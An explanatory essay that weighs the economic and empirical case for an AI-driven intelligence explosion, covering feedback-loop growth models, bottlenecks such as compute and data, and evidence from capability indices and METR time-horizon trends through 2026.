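Ord estimates that generation times range from seconds for changes to the programs that surround a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a new generation of chipmaking machines. The fastest loops probably can't go far alone, because they leave the model itself unchanged. He finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Progress would start out exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens generation times, settle into a much faster exponential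 once they can't get any shorter, and then level off near a ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit when research is very fast, and that rising difficulty can later end the acceleration.

A model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not necessarily in its intelligence. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But an unlimited number of them might still be poor at some things. He doubts that today's methods, even with unlimited compute, would produce a system that excels at tasks where no program can judge the quality of the result.

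*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses human researchers to illustrate the same gap. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper calls this implausible, so its model treats efficiency separately from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.

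### When some tasks still need people

The argument so far assumes that AI does all the research. In their 2019 paper "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied what happens when AI does only some of it. New Things Under the Sun (2022), a website about research on innovation, explains their results with a simple story about inventors.

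In the story, civilisation climbs a staircase of technology, and each step takes twice as much inventing as the last. If the number of human inventors doubles every century, civilisation climbs one step per century. Suppose instead that robots do the inventing, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them. The next step then takes twice the work but has ten times the workers, so it takes a fifth of the time. If one step takes a century, the next three take 20 years, four years and less than one year. If each step only quadruples the number of robots, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If each step less than doubles the number, progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder, which is the same threshold as r = 1.

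Aghion, Jones and Jones then divide invention into a very large number of necessary tasks. If machines take over all of them, growth accelerates as in the story. If people still do some of the tasks, and those tasks are important enough, growth stays steady and there is no singularity, even if machines become extremely good at everything else.

Suppose a research project takes people ten months, and AI can do nine months of that work but people must do the rest. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 1.9 months, about a fifth of the original time. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.09 months, about a ninth of the original time. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make the project more than ten times as fast, because people would still need a month for their part. Thorstad uses the same point, from Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single persistent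 bottleneck can slow the whole process.

The limit rises if AI keeps taking over more tasks. When AI takes over half of the remaining month of human work, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 to 20, and another halving raises it to 40. If each halving takes equally long, the maximum grows exponentially. It can grow faster than that only if the halvings come closer and closer together or AI eventually takes over the last essential task. Growth therefore depends heavily on whether a few tasks will still need humans, and for how long.

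The argument assumes that the remaining human tasks are essential. If researchers could make up for missing human judgement by running many more automated experiments, for instance, partial automation would speed up research more than this arithmetic suggests. People may also still do some tasks only because they are slightly better at them than AI, in which case AI could replace them with a modest loss of quality.

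### Loops that strengthen each other

Besides speeding up software research, AI could help design chips, build factories and earn the money to pay for more of both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, extends the growth equation to a network of research sectors.

Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, as when better chips allow more experiments on AI software. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops exceeds the effect of diminishing returns, even if the feedback within software is too weak to do this alone.

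A small change to the earlier example can turn a falling growth rate into a rising one. Let a be 1 and b be 1.2. With fixed compute, the growth rate falls as A^(−0.2), as in the slow column of the table. Suppose instead that every doubling of software efficiency also leads to about 32 percent more compute, because better AI designs better chips and earns more money. Research effort then rises as A^1.4, and the growth rate rises as A^0.2, as in the fast column. In practice, the extra compute would arrive late, since chip factories and data centres take years to build.

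Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulation produced a singularity within six years, meaning that quantities in the model, including automated research labour, reached infinity. They report that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if tasks are automated fast enough, which fits the arithmetic of the ten-month project.

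The six years follow from the simulation's assumptions, most importantly that AI already does all software research. The simulation is therefore little help in predicting when, or whether, this will happen. It does show that explosive growth could begin before machines have taken over most of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves an empirical estimate of the threshold, with economic feedback included, to future research.

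According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that spread between companies can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even if no single company's research is. So a company could be part of an explosion even if its own progress shows no sign of running away.

### The case in September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas and is probably the most prominent current statement of the case. Its more than twenty authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, two of the NBER paper's four authors, also co-wrote this one, so the two papers aren't independent.

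Chan and colleagues ask whether AI could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because it gives the fastest feedback. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The speedup would come from the loop in the growth equation, in which better AI enlarges the research workforce.

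Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

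The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top human researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that no compute is set aside for experiments or customers. Even at the lower end, the workforce would be hundreds of times larger than any company's present staff. It could keep growing because better software lowers the cost of running each AI researcher. Chan and colleagues think that even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

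The acceleration can be estimated from the growth equation with full automation. Published estimates of its parameters are very uncertain, but their averages are a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

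An a of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although in Jones's model researchers get in one another's way. If we set a to 1 and reduce b so that r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends little on the exact value of a and far more on r staying well above 1.

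Before the pace of progress rises tenfold, software efficiency must also double about eight and a half times, making it roughly 360 times higher on the same hardware. With the original numbers, the formula reaches infinity only about two months after the tenfold speed-up, so the calculation extends close to the point where the formula has to fail, and r may drop below 1 before then.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems, including that r must eventually fall below 1. The available estimates come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software research may have come from more computing power. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue. But most estimates leave out some kinds of software improvement, such as better training after the first stage, so the true r could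 be higher.

Chan and colleagues discuss other obstacles, though they say direct evidence is missing for several of them. Experiments may need more compute as models grow, and if that need grows as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible. Some fields lack the data or fast feedback that AI needs to learn from. A few tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs can take three months or more.

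They find a "coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion that is consistent with the evidence so far, and they think the stakes justify urgent preparation. They also say that AI has not yet raised the productivity of AI research as much as an explosion requires, though newer systems are probably getting close. The paper makes a good case that an explosion is possible but a much weaker one that it is likely, because its central calculation starts from full automation of AI research and assumes that r stays well above 1 through more than eight doublings of software efficiency.

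## What could keep the feedback loop from running away?

A fully automated research loop keeps accelerating only while r, the returns to research, stays above 1. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could accelerate long enough to reach a singularity. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, that physical resources and laws set limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He doesn't think these reasons make a singularity impossible, but he thinks its defenders owe strong arguments and haven't supplied them.

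His demand for extraordinary evidence suits the hypothesis he attacks, in which growth continues until machines are as far above humans as humans are above mice. It has less force against the more modest claim of Chan and colleagues that AI might compress years of AI progress into months. In the calculation based on their figures, progress becomes ten times faster once software is roughly 360 times more efficient, after about 17 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports an even larger gain between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026, as the compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700. GPT-2 is a small model, and gains at that scale may not carry over to the largest ones. Still, the claim is extraordinary more for the speed of the improvement than for its size.

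### Harder ideas, more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that the US regulator approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

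Computer chips are the best-known case of progress getting harder to sustain. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that keeping Moore's law going took over 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at about the same rate only because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

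These figures are more favorable to an intelligence explosion than they look. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the 18-fold rise in research effort amounted to a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore supported about five doublings of transistor counts, which corresponds to an r of about 5. If every doubling of transistor counts had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated, even though each idea was harder to find than the last. Progress didn't accelerate, because chips couldn't do research, and the number of researchers grew by about 7 percent a year however good the chips became.

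A company can copy AI researchers, unlike human ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a scenario in which each generation of AI adds to the effort that produces the next. A sceptic then has to show that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the workforce grows, not merely that it rises.

Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He grants that human research slows partly because people must master large bodies of knowledge, which AI handles better. But he argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. This is true, and after enough progress it could push r below 1, even if r starts much higher. The estimate of 5 for chips is also weak evidence about AI software, where published estimates average about 1.4 and some are lower. Thorstad concedes that falling productivity may not seriously threaten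 research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objection is stronger against forecasts that require more growth.

### Turing and the skill of designing machines

Chalmers answers the worry about diminishing returns by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad calls this the observational argument. It relies on a single case from the first years of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries or run short of resources, so even a firm sceptic can agree that returns were high then.

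Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with skill at designing machines. He says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design skill alone. The Turing example would then have to show that a small advantage in design skill produced a machine with far more design skill, but it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design skill. It also isn't clear that Turing's advantage over the average person was small.

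Thorstad's answer rebuts the example but leaves open whether better AI systems are proportionately better at designing AI. Nobody could test this in Turing's day because no machine designed other machines.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) takes the distinction between intelligence and design skill further by separating the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. Deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition by then, but better speech recognition had not in turn improved deep learning, and people had to do that work. He points out that people also find it much easier to learn a new task than to get better at learning in general.

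That description fit AI in 2016, but it no longer does. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to discover better algorithms. Its discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 percent. A system that writes code and runs experiments can improve AI in the course of its ordinary work, though a 1 percent saving is far from a runaway loop.

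Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special tipping point. He places it on a long spectrum from cockroaches through mice to people, and asks whether the runaway is supposed to begin at the level of the average person or the cleverest person ever. In the growth equation, the runaway depends on whether AI can take over the remaining essential research tasks, rather than on whether it reaches a particular level of human intelligence. AI may be able to take over those tasks while it is still worse than most people at other things.

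### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Better hardware requires mines, factories, power stations and a lot of money. Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a delay in any one could hold up the rest. Chipmakers are also close to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and a circuit overheats if too much energy passes through it.

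So far these limits have not stopped the growth of AI hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. But much of this growth comes from buying more chips, and companies can't keep tripling their spending for long. Local opposition is another obstacle, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

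A software-driven explosion would avoid most of these delays because it runs on existing chips. Thorstad replies that software may have little room left to improve, since researchers have been working on search methods and neural networks for a long time. The 700-fold gain since 2019 suggests there was plenty of room then, but how much remains is unknown.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and eight other economists expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the whole becomes not quite twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The result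 could be a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of an explosion and then fades.

AI researchers would turn to whichever process was slowing the others down, and if they could improve it, the spurt would last longer. The processes most likely to resist improvement are those where testing an idea is slow and expensive, such as designing a model's basic architecture.

Walsh considers more abstract limits. Intelligence may have a ceiling, and he sees no reason why it must be far above the human level. The ceiling must be well above human level in at least some fields, since programs have long beaten the best players at chess and Go. He also appeals to computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. If each additional item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. Some problems will therefore be too hard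 for any machine to solve. But Walsh acknowledges that much of AI consists of finding approximate solutions to problems that are intractable in the worst case. An AI system doesn't need perfect solutions to outdo human researchers, who can't find them either.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

AI systems that do research need compute both to run and to carry out experiments. If better software doubles their number while the compute for experiments stays the same, each has half as much to experiment with. They may be able to adapt by designing experiments more carefully, running only the most promising ones and learning from smaller tests, or they may just have to wait for the same chips.

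Economists describe the two cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

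If L is the amount of labour and K the amount of compute, and both have equal weight, the usual formula for research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. In the table, compute stays fixed at 1 and only the number of researchers increases.

| Researchers | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
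| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | just under 2 |

In the last column, even a million researchers couldn't double the original effort. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a software-driven explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI. If σ is above 1, the ordinary threshold of r = 1 applies. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, too low for an explosion.

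To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company probably had at the time. They then tested how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

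The baseline specification gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and companies responded by buying far more compute per employee.

The second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. Useful experiments may have to grow with the models, in which case an experiment near the scale of the best models costs more each year even as compute gets cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu account for this, they estimate σ at −0.10. Their model rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two specifications therefore give opposite answers to the question in the paper's title, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right.

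The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, because the method uses only changes. But if the ratio has shifted over the years, both estimates of σ could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to such a shift, since a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

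Even with better data on the same companies, σ may be different during an explosion. Research labour would multiply by hundreds or thousands, far beyond anything these companies have experienced.

The best reply to the compute objection is that AI might learn to do more with small experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as constant, and a constant factor doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. If it rose as AI researchers improved, compute would limit progress less.

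### How strong is the loop today?

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that drive it, such as computing power. He relies on Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in games and scientific prediction. Walsh gives a simpler version of the argument, adapted from Vinge, in which a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

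But linear gains in ability can sustain a loop if each equal step in ability raises research effort by the same percentage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates whether the steps are big enough. It measures ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

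strength = returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software

Above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and computing hardware stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

To estimate the returns to research, they start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. They set the returns at 1 because staff numbers and computing capacity have also roughly tripled each year. For the last number, they plot ECI scores against training compute and assume that improving software efficiency helps as much as adding compute, so tripling either adds about 7 points.

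The middle number is the one they can't look up, so they work out how large it would have to be. If software efficiency triples, models gain 7 ECI points. To keep up the pace, those 7 points must also triple research effort, so each point has to add about 15 percent. (This is a continuous rate, like continuously compounded interest. As an ordinary percentage it is nearer 17.) Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are about one ECI point apart. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

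Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the real figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own). Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made software engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to run away. To reach that threshold, the gain over the same 16 points would have to be almost twelvefold.

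Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research, so research as a whole must have sped up less than engineering. But the 9 percent gain per point is an average, and the effect of each point probably grew over the period. If the first 8 points raised productivity by only 20 percent and the last 8 brought the rest of the fourfold gain, recent models would already be adding about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

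The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the same scale. He gives more weight to what AI achieves in real research than to what engineers say about it. On OpenAI's own research tasks, its models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time on those that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and the rate fell on longer tasks. In a second post, Naam adds that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, doubling the tokens goes with about 7 percent more experiments.

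The next table shows how the result of Cunningham's formula changes with two of its inputs. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. The calculation also assumes that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but that estimate covers only pretraining. One estimate for the whole process of building a model is a tenfold gain each year.

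| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Strength if software improves 3× a year | Strength if software improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The top left result falls within Naam's range, while the bottom right one is an acceleration already under way. A gain of 1.6 times, matching the rise in experiments at OpenAI, would give about 0.19 in the first column, also within Naam's range. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI figures cover a different period and an experiment may be worth more or less than it used to be. But it suggests that much of the gap between the estimates comes from how one measures AI's contribution to research.

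The assumed growth of research effort, threefold a year, is another weak point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while software improves at the old pace, the returns to research are below 1 and the loop is weaker than the table suggests. The surge could also mean OpenAI finds AI labour much more valuable than before.

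According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

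Their finding is weaker evidence against an explosion than it may seem. Each unit of progress in chips also took more and more researchers, yet r was about 5. The finding also depends heavily on the unit used to measure progress. One ECI point requires about 17 percent more effective compute at any level, so each later point takes a larger absolute increase even if research itself gets no harder. Rising input requirements show that the feedback loop has something to overcome, but not whether it is strong enough to do so.

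None of these calculations is very reliable. In a short note for METR, two of the nine economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, describe their calibration as "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Naam calls his tentative and says he could be wrong. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold in 2026, which is some evidence that no runaway had begun. They are less useful for predicting 2028, because all the inputs are changing and the most important one has hardly been measured.

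### Data, crowds of agents and friction

Even a strong feedback loop could run short of training data. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and train on them, but many other fields have no quick way to check answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that this lack could make progress considerably slower than in forecasts where superhuman AI arrives within a year of automated research. Some of the past progress credited to algorithms may also have come from better data, such as better-filtered pretraining text. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives only a one-time boost.

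Optimists reply that automated researchers would start with code, where results are easy to check. They would build practice environments for the next models, then discover a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does, so that a small amount of human data would be enough for a new field. The argument depends mostly on discovering that method, which probably requires a new approach to AI, according to Transformer. A shortage of data in fields where results are hard to check might therefore limit what the resulting AI can do in those fields without stopping the software feedback loop.

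Models of an intelligence explosion also assume that large numbers of AI researchers would speed up research. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the evidence on AI agents working in parallel suggests otherwise. He says that more agents often finish a job sooner, but that they help much less with problems too hard for any single agent, and sometimes the gains stop altogether.

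He illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Doubling output takes twice as many agents if output grows in proportion to their number, four times as many if it grows as the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows as their number raised to the power of 0.1. If output grows only with the logarithm of their number, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount. The logarithmic case would make *a* in the growth equation shrink towards zero as the workforce expands, so any increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would eventually outweigh the extra labour.

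But the evidence from teams of agents working on one hard problem may not carry over to AI research. Much of that research consists of small, separate improvements that agents can look for with little coordination. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, where great persistence turns up many easy results. Better software can also make each agent more capable as well as cheaper, but Naam's curves cover only adding copies of the same model. Naam's argument is strongest if progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, which he thinks a runaway would need.

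Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects too much friction for the feedback loop to run away. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he identifies three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: models can keep producing new models, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process loses no efficiency. He thinks friction breaks all three, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

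The difficulty of improving models could also slow the feedback loop. An AI agent can lower a single error score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and users may not find the model with the lowest error more useful. Lambert estimates that the last 1 to 3 percent of performance accounts for over 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searches automatically for better model designs, but it never changed how he worked.

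People are another source of friction. Lambert writes that one researcher can benefit greatly from directing three or four agents, but few can make good use of thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Managers also have to decide which projects get compute, and he doubts that companies would let AI models use billions of dollars' worth of it without supervision.

The limit on human attention has already loosened in at least one case. When OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, it reported that around 10,000 agents had worked at the same time during an 88-hour run. Nobody wrote a separate task list for each agent, but the agents had a single, precisely stated goal, whereas Lambert's examples are about deciding which of many goals to pursue.

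Friction also doesn't rule out acceleration by itself. If half of every gain is lost to coordination and failed experiments, the loop is half as strong, but its strength can still exceed 1 if it would otherwise have been above 2. Lambert's argument requires the losses to grow as models improve. He expects them to, because the more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more their work overlaps. Companies could measure in their own research whether better models reduce that overlap faster than adding agents and compute increases it, but they have published little about this.

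## Has AI progress begun to speed up?

If AI has started to speed up AI research, AI systems should be improving faster now than they were a few years ago. Fast progress alone doesn't show this. If an index of AI ability rises 15 points every year, the changes may be enormous, but the pace is constant. Progress is accelerating only if the yearly gain grows, for example from 15 points one year to 20 or 30 the next.

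AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as a burst of hiring, higher spending on chips, a large new source of data or a better training method. Only a speedup caused by AI doing research is direct evidence of the feedback loop.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI assigns every AI model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

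score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

and then searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and another a difficulty of 160, both with a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 scores 88 percent on the easier benchmark and 12 percent on the harder one. A model with a capability of 160 scores 98 and 50 percent, so the improvement shows mainly on the harder benchmark. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Epoch AI fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

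Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. It later put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167, so the record rose by about 16 points a year after GPT-5. The pace therefore nearly doubled in 2024 and has stayed about the same since.

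Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capabilities and found strong evidence in three of them that progress had sped up since 2023. The probable cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Two straight lines fit the three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models were ahead from the start and then improved two to three times as fast. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 on the index, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then the best model without reasoning, scored 135. Several other curves fit each measure about as well, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise growth rate.

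This episode suggests that a new training method can almost double the pace of AI progress while AI does little of the research. The faster pace then held steady for two years.

### Task length in human time

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. In 2025 METR combined three sets of software tasks, which Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes. The easiest are single steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest include research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. METR measured how long human experts need for each task, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t minutes is roughly

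P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon refers to the human's working time. The model itself may finish much sooner.

The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50 percent success but only 27 minutes for 80 percent. Those two estimates give a k of about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 95 percent only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less.

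In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the 50 percent success threshold is the main flaw of METR's graph, because reliability is the central problem of current AI and the graph doesn't measure it. He is right that the graph doesn't show what AI can do reliably. But his objection has less force against the trend, since the 80 percent horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50 percent one, as Witkin acknowledges in *Against the METR graph*.

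Nathan Witkin also objects that METR uses only tasks that a program can score, which excludes work that needs value judgements. He says the tasks involve no other agents, seldom require a model to economise on a limited resource, and rarely attach severe consequences to mistakes. He argues, too, that METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of ordinary office work. These problems would distort the measured growth rate only if their effect changed over time, which could happen if developers increasingly train their models on tasks like METR's.

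METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published a revised version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added long tasks and removed some flawed ones. The doubling time in this version is 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, only about a third of one doubling.

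Taken literally, a doubling time of 89 days means growth of about seventeenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised version, gives a more cautious figure of about tenfold, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. On this account, the acceleration is temporary and comes from spending on reinforcement learning, which companies could for a while expand much faster than their total compute because they started from a small base.

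The trend becomes very hard to measure in 2026, because METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some of its tasks, and the latest models fail few. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours soon afterwards, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its best-known graph can't show whether progress accelerated in 2026.

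### Twice as fast on which scale?

Even with perfect measurements, the size of an acceleration would depend on the scale used, because ability, like intelligence, has no natural unit. The next table uses the horizons Timothy Lee gives for four models.

| From | To | Months between | Horizon | Pace in hours per year | Pace in doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | o1 | 21 | 4 to 40 minutes | 0.3 | 1.9 |
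| o1 | GPT-5 | 8 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.5 | 3.3 |
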